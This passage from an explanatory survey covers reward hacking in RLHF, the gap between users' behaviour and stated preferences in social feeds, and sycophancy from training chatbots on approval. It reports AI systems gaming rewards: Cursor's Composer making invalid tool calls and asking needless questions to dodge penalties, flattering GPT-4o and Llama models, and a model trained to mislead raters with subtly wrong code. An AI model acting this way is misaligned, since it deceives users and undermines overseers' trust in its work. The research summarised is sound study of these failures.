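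In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) try to limit the harm from a faulty reward model. They assume that much of this harm comes when the model scores a bad answer above the average for its group, so that the update makes the answer more likely instead of less. Their method gives less weight to answers that a small change in the reward model would move to the other side of the average. It beat the alternatives in most of their tests.

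Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for a range of plausible reward functions. In their experiment, training the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions reached a peak gold score of only 0.79. This was lower than the scores for PPO (1.20) and GRPO (1.27), which trust the reward more. Their own method reached 1.43 by training the policy to minimise its worst regret, which is the gap between its result and the best possible result under the same reward function. Both of these studies, like Gao and colleagues', use a gold model in place of people.

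### Reward errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward make no difference to training, and a few speed it up. Shang and colleagues show why with the policy gradient rule from section 2, under which an answer's logit changes on average in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

An error in an answer's reward hardly matters if the policy almost never gives that answer, because the first factor is close to zero. It also usually does no harm if a poor answer gets −0.5 instead of −0.9, as long as both rewards are below average, because the policy moves away from the answer either way.

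The helpful errors in the reward involve mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.3, and the others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and may take a very long time to leave it. Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, the best answer's logit grows at 0.020, and the mediocre answer's logit falls. The policy therefore reaches the best answer sooner with the faulty reward than with the true reward.

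Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof covers a single question, a simplified policy and exact average updates instead of updates estimated from samples.

They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including a case where the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed without it. To judge a reward, a designer therefore needs to know what the model already tends to do.

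### Cursor's Composer

Cursor has encountered reward hacking in a working product. Its Tab model, described in section 2, suggests the programmer's next edit. Its larger model, Composer, carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on users' responses. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it.

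Jackson and colleagues report that, in a comparison on live users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. They also describe two ways the model got more reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Policy gradient makes this easy to learn because each punished failure raises the probability of the alternatives, including invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

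In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If its rewards were like Tab's simplified ones, an edit with less than a 25% chance of success would have a negative expected reward, so asking a question, which earns 0, would be the better choice. Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing in such cases, but Composer's users had asked for some work, so avoiding the edit was a loophole. A question is sometimes the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

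Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect alerts the company to a flaw.

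The argument is reasonable for tricks that users notice. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a third question instead will complain or give up. But Cursor says it found the questions through monitoring, which means employees were watching a number that the reward didn't include. Designers of a simulation can do the same by holding back a second set of tests. Cursor also gives no figures on how quickly it finds such tricks in live use compared with simulation, and its customers have to put up with the tricks while it looks for them.

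User feedback can't reflect problems that users haven't seen. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole or a design that makes the code hard to change may take months to cause trouble. A trick that users like, such as flattery, would raise the reward without producing any complaints. Both of the tricks that Jackson and colleagues describe worked because the reward did not capture what users want. They write that if the reward truly captures this, raising it must make the model better, which is true by definition.

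## Do people's actions show what they want?

Platforms have records of what their users do, but not of what they want. Suppose a man watches clips of street fights on a video app for an hour and a half one night, then says in a survey the next day that he wants to see fewer of them. Even if the app logs every second correctly, the company still won't know whether it served him well.

Suppose a man loses sleep after watching ninety minutes of fight clips on an app. His revealed preference is what an observer infers from his behaviour, in this case that he likes fight clips. His stated preference is what he tells a survey. His reflective preference is what he would endorse after informed thought, and it may differ from both. If he weighed the clips against the lost sleep, he might want the app to stop at midnight, or he might decide that ninety minutes of rubbish was what he needed after a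 bad day.

Feeds that rank by predicted engagement rely on revealed preference, the idea that people's actions show what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have often favoured this approach too, because what people say may not predict what they do. But if people often do things they don't want to do, a company that cares only about its users and measures their engagement perfectly can still make them worse off.

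### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that infers what users want from what they do to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and looks at one item after another. Four numbers describe what happens:

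- W is what the deliberate self could gain elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the deliberate self is still interested.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the deliberate self can decide anything.

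A session has two phases. While the deliberate self is interested, it gains v − W per item on average, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items. After that it gets nothing from the content and loses W on every further item, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. So

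expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items per session and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The company tries out content with different levels of moreishness:

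| Moreishness (p) | Extra items | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only session length will choose the fifth row, where the user gains nothing from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If the company makes the app slightly more moreish still, the user quits "cold turkey". The company would find this baffling, because every earlier increase had made sessions longer.

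Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the company keeps p at 0 and finds better content, so that the user wants 13 items instead of 10, utility rises from 5 to 6.5. The average session is then 13 items long, the same as in the third row of the table, where utility is only 2. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these changes it has made.

### Salad and chips

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because what makes a video hard to leave can also make it better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility now rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls, even though the user watches one item too many at the peak. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where the user watches 18.6 items and again gains nothing.

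Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish content that is like salad from content like chips. Guests who eat more salad mostly want more, so a host who keeps refilling the bowl does no harm. With chips, guests eat more mostly on impulse. The researchers prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A feed may contain both kinds of content, and people differ in what they find hard to stop consuming.

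A design feature can help users with one kind of content and harm them with the other. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which has no value in itself and neither hooks users nor satisfies them. In the first example, with p at 0.8, the reminders raise the user's utility from 1 to about 1.3. With p at 0.2, they lower it from 4.75 to about 3.7, because they waste the time of a user who was unlikely to stay too long.

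Asking people how long they meant to stay is one way to find out which kind of content a feed has. If a user wanted ten items and saw 14, they saw four too many, which implies a moreishness of 0.8 in this model. But eliminating this regretted time would be the wrong goal, because people who never open the app have none, and the best feed in the example where v rises with p still has one regretted item per session.

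### Users without an inner conflict

Engagement can mislead a company even when users never act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos that one short video could have replaced. Suppose the time each video takes is worth 1 to the user elsewhere (W = 1) and the user never acts on impulse (p = 0). Two videos worth 4 each then give the user a net utility of 6. Ten videos worth 1.4 each give only 4, but they make the session five times as long.

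*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a different failure, among users who always pick whatever they like best. Its imaginary platform recommends two items per visit and counts the visit as a success if the user picks either one. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth about −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans (about 99 each, if one person in 100 is a fan). The platform doesn't know who the fans are.

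When fans of niche items are rare enough, showing only popular items gets the most engagement. A typical user picks something on 84% of visits when both items shown are popular, compared with 76% when one of the two is niche. A fan's choice counts as one success whether they settle for a popular item or find one they love, so the metric gives the platform very little reason to look for fans.

Besbes and colleagues propose showing users one popular item and one niche item at first, then returning to popular items for those who skip the niche one. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this raises average utility by 53% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. Nearly all of the gain goes to a few users whose enjoyment is set extremely high in the model, so the 53% shouldn't be read as a forecast for a real feed. But the same pattern appeared in many of their simulations with a smoother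 spread of tastes. A platform that looked only one visit ahead would have a reason to object, because it would lose 10.6% of its engagement.

### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference differ on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This second list reflects whom each person chose to follow, so a difference between the lists shows what the algorithm added. Participants then saw the roughly twenty tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

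The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which stops people from picking out flattering results afterwards. They reported the differences in standard deviations. If two groups of scores follow bell curves 0.06 standard deviations apart, a random score from the higher group beats one from the lower group 52% of the time, compared with 70% when the curves are 0.75 apart.

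| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
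| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

When asked, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm overall, but for political tweets they preferred a simple list of recent ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm's advantage is therefore clearer in how people spend their time than in what they say they prefer.

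One of the five hypotheses, that the algorithm would leave readers happier and less angry, was wrong. Milli and colleagues had reasoned that a company wants people to come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other emotions the survey measured.

The study compares single moments rather than months of use, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users. A reader may also feel worse about the other side right after a hostile tweet without any lasting change. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which Guess and others found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how people felt about their political opponents.

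### Ranking by what people say

In an analysis they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader had said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they said no, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, fewer partisan tweets and more happiness than the algorithm's feed.

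The drop in hostility was mostly in attacks on readers' own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers had also rejected tweets from the other side, so a feed built on stated preferences could become an echo chamber, calmer than an engagement feed but with fewer opposing views.

It is uncertain how far this would happen on a real platform, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by an algorithm that favours engagement. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, but it defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. People may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as by reflex, in which case asking them what they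 want would not remove the preference.

### Some actions match people's values better than others

"Engagement" covers many actions, and they don't all differ from what people say in the same way. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts those users could have seen, then compared the two orderings of values by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

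Posts from the accounts people followed partly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts had a slightly negative correlation with people's own values (−0.15). The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues then looked at what people did with the posts they saw:

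| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost and like things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. X gives a reply far more weight than a like (see section 4), and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this starts a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the feed shows them more such posts.

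The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 149 people in the study took 961 actions in total, and if the overall share of 6.8% applies, only about 65 of those were replies. The study also observed the feed without changing it, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch. And a person's values are not the same as what they want from a feed, since someone who ranks caring for others above everything may still open X for jokes.

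People's news habits show a similar split. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. The participants blamed feeds that favour engagement over quality. When they put together feeds for an imaginary person, they chose better sources, though they still included some entertaining posts, and were more satisfied with these feeds than with one designed for engagement. The study reports on only 20 people, and the researchers excluded volunteers who showed no gap, so it describes how young people make sense of the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

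### Time people would rather not have spent

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) compares two kinds of behaviour, rather than comparing what people say with what they do. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some of them, chosen at random, could use the app to set daily limits on each of these. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that cut into their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of self-control problems, by which they mean using more than one would have chosen in advance. People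 who expected to do as they wished would have no reason to pay for a limit.

A separate random group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while made it easier to keep using them less, which is evidence of habit.

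Habit makes the self-control problem bigger in the long run. People would not have chosen in advance to spend the 22 minutes they cut with limits, and each of those minutes also raises their demand on later days. Using an economic model that includes both effects, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That figure depends on simplifying assumptions about demand and how fast habits fade. It also comes from volunteers in 2020, during the pandemic, whom the researchers guided through setting limits. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out habits, so it may understate how much a moreish feed can increase people's use over time.

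People vary widely around this average. In a policy paper, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% wanted no change in the time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

People can also overuse something that benefits them overall. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of the self-control problem at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, but cite estimates that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value. In the experiment, people who earned bonuses scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and anxiety did not change significantly. A field experiment by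 the same economists and others, published in 2025, had people stay off Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks and found a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations. Small gains are what one would expect if people overuse something they also value.

Another 2025 study, by Bursztyn and colleagues, found a reason to doubt revealed preference that is unrelated to self-control. As Allcott and colleagues summarise it, people value a platform when everyone else is on it and they would be left out, but some would rather it did not exist. A student who checks an app every day because all her friends are there is making a sensible choice. Her use shows that she prefers being on it to being the only one off it, but not whether she would like the whole group to leave.

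### In defence of behaviour

Survey answers have faults that behaviour doesn't. People can claim to like something without spending any time on it. They may also say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, or what makes them look good, such as that they prefer foreign news to celebrity gossip. If this explained the whole gap between what people say they want and what they watch, the man with the fight clips would want exactly what he watches and be too embarrassed to say so.

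Wanting to look fair-minded probably doesn't explain the whole gap on Twitter. People with that motive would presumably have turned down attacks on the other side as well as attacks on their own, but people didn't reject both. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having participants choose posts for an imaginary person, but the participants might not want the same feed themselves.

The limits in *Digital Addiction* are stronger evidence, because setting one is an action with consequences. But Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes sign up for similar commitments by mistake or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used them most also scored higher on other signs of a self-control problem, which makes it hard to explain the result as politeness.

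People may also enjoy things they would not choose on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate self's gains as the user's utility, which they acknowledge is a choice of perspective. In the worked example with p at 0.8, the four extra items lower the user's utility from 5 to 1. If the impulsive self gets 0.8 of real pleasure from each of them and that pleasure counts, utility falls only to 4.2. Whether it should count cannot be settled from a log of behaviour.

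People's deliberate choices can be wrong as well. Someone who plans their week on a Sunday afternoon, when they aren't tired, may leave no room for the rest they will need by Thursday. If they break the plan on Thursday, they know how tired they are, which they didn't know when they made it.

### Paternalism

If people's behaviour doesn't reliably show what they want, someone has to decide when to disregard it, and critics object that this treats adults as children. A cap of one hour a day would help the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes to a self-control problem, but it would harm people who are happy as they are.

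A limit that people set for themselves mostly avoids this objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's judgement. It can still be too rigid, since someone who has used up their thirty minutes of Instagram may need it to find the address of a party. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants limits that they could extend after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait lets people decide deliberately, and they can still choose to continue.

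Other measures give people less say. Australia has banned children under 16 from the main platforms, and New York has passed a law against showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues suggest that rules should restrict addictive features but not those that are merely engaging. They call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it when it is there. This definition at least relies on users' own judgement, but they say that research on how to tell the two kinds of feature apart is still lacking.

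The charge of paternalism is weaker against a change to a feed's ranking than against a ban, because a feed has to put something at the top. A company that gives replies ten times the weight of likes has already made a choice for its users, and leaving the ranking unchanged keeps that choice in place.

But the objection returns when the problem is what people say they want. If they say they want fewer posts from political opponents, a platform that shows those posts anyway for the good of democracy overrides a considered choice, not an impulse. Milli and colleagues tried a compromise: many tweets had tied scores, so they broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostile content and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. It also didn't override anyone's answers, because it only reordered tweets that a reader had rated equally.

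### What people would want on reflection

Researchers could settle many of these disputes if they could observe reflective preferences, meaning what people would want after informed thought. They can record clicks and survey answers, but in most cases the informed thought never takes place. Nobody weighs up each of the thousand posts a feed might show them today. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as a limit someone sets the day before, a feed someone puts together carefully, or regret the next morning. These give people a bit more time or distance than a click does, but not full information.

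A person may not always have a single, definite want that could be observed. Kim and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who separates what a person would desire if rational and informed, what is good for that person, and what is morally right. These can conflict. After careful thought, a woman might conclude that she wants to follow a war closely, that it would be better for her not to, and that she has a duty to do so anyway. "What she would endorse on reflection" is therefore ambiguous unless someone specifies whether she is reflecting on what she wants, what is good for her, or what is right.

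People's answers can also depend on whether they are asked about each item or about the whole. Someone might say yes to each of fifty political posts when asked about them one at a time, and also say that fifty is far too many for one feed. Both answers are sincere, and thinking more about each post wouldn't remove the conflict. Some people may not have reached a view at all. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them. The feed may also shape what people prefer, which section 8 discusses.

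The idea is still meaningful. Almost any reasonable way of thinking it over may lead the man with the fight clips to conclude that he would rather have slept. But two equally careful people, or one person on two different days, could give different answers about how many posts a voter should see from the other party.

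## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

Developers can learn what users think of a chatbot's reply by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. This costs almost nothing, and it works even for poems and personal advice. The ratings also come from the people the product is for, whereas paid labelers follow a company's guidelines and often judge replies to other people's requests.

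Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and he presses thumbs-up. He asked because he doesn't know much about restaurants, so he can't check the answer. He rates it within seconds, a year or more before the restaurant's accounts could show whether the advice was good. He was also hoping to hear yes, so he might have given a thumbs-down to a reply that warned him how risky restaurants are.

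Unlike the impulse to watch the fight clips in section 6, his thumbs-up is a judgment he would still stand by the next morning. He sincerely thinks the answer is good, but he may be wrong. A chatbot that learns from such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

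OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings likely amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

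OpenAI hasn't given the weights of its rewards, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can combine to favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.83 to 0.68, so adding them would pass a test. A second addition with the same scores and weight would also pass on its own, but with both in place the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

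OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was the wrong call.

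The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure success by thumbs ratings, users' choices between replies, and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a reward based on those ratings will train the model to flatter, and the flattering model will then score well in a test that uses the same ratings. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing, because they judged the model against a standard of good behaviour rather than by what users liked.

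The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore also helped to expose the fault, and people who complained in words could explain what they disliked, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-down.

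In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. It later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes have volunteers try new versions before release.

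### Training on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case can't show the effect of approval alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a cleaner test by researchers at Meta, compared three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval.

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han and colleagues used a million conversations to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered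 at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training raised hearts by 9.7% and 28%, as intended. Han and colleagues calculate that the smaller gain could be anything from about 1% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because they treated every prompt as independent. If a few enthusiasts give many of the hearts, as User M did in LambdaMOO, the result could change depending on which group those users happen to fall into.

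Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues reported the larger drop as 16%, but the helpfulness score comes from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point, so only the direction of the change means much.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and answered one user's gibberish with "Bye!" several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

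People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The user may have been thanking the chatbot for an answer five messages earlier, but the farewell gets the credit. This is the credit-assignment problem from section 2.

The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. But it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. That doesn't show that extra hearts make people stay, since people who already like the chatbot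 are likely to both give more hearts and keep using it.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Well before the GPT-4o update, researchers suspected that training on human ratings encouraged sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

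To see whether ratings could explain this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but people also tended to prefer more truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

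Training can turn a preference that small into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the usual method, in which training maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original policy. It ends with

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, this becomes

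new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap in reward)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer the reply that agrees over the one that corrects it 56% of the time. A standard reward model would score the agreeing reply higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training on this reward, it would agree 24% of the time at β = 1, 46% at β = 5 and 74% at β = 10, where a larger β means stronger optimization for reward. A chatbot that originally agreed 0.1% of the time would reach 1.1% even at β = 10, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

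Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then tried best-of-n sampling (section 5). Choosing from more replies made a chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others. The same kind of training can therefore make a chatbot more truthful if correcting replies get the higher reward.

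Whether ratings favor agreement depends partly on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three sets of human ratings. They used a language model to judge how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophancy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

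| Ratings | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. But when users had an invalid view of a moral or personal question, Chatbot Arena's raters clearly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's slightly favoured correction. The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters may not account for the whole difference.

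Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote a request also rates the reply, though they didn't test this. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold the same belief. If they are right, thumbs ratings are an especially poor training signal, because the rater is always the person who asked.

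Even independent raters can't penalise errors they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback, and finds that the training taught the model to convince people of wrong answers. On a programming task, the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the raters designed. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for.

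### What sycophantic answers do to users

The chatbot's praise would do little harm if the man with the restaurant ignored it, but experiments suggest that people often don't ignore such flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The chatbots were of GPT-4o's generation, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

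Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version to endorse the participant's actions and another to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones.

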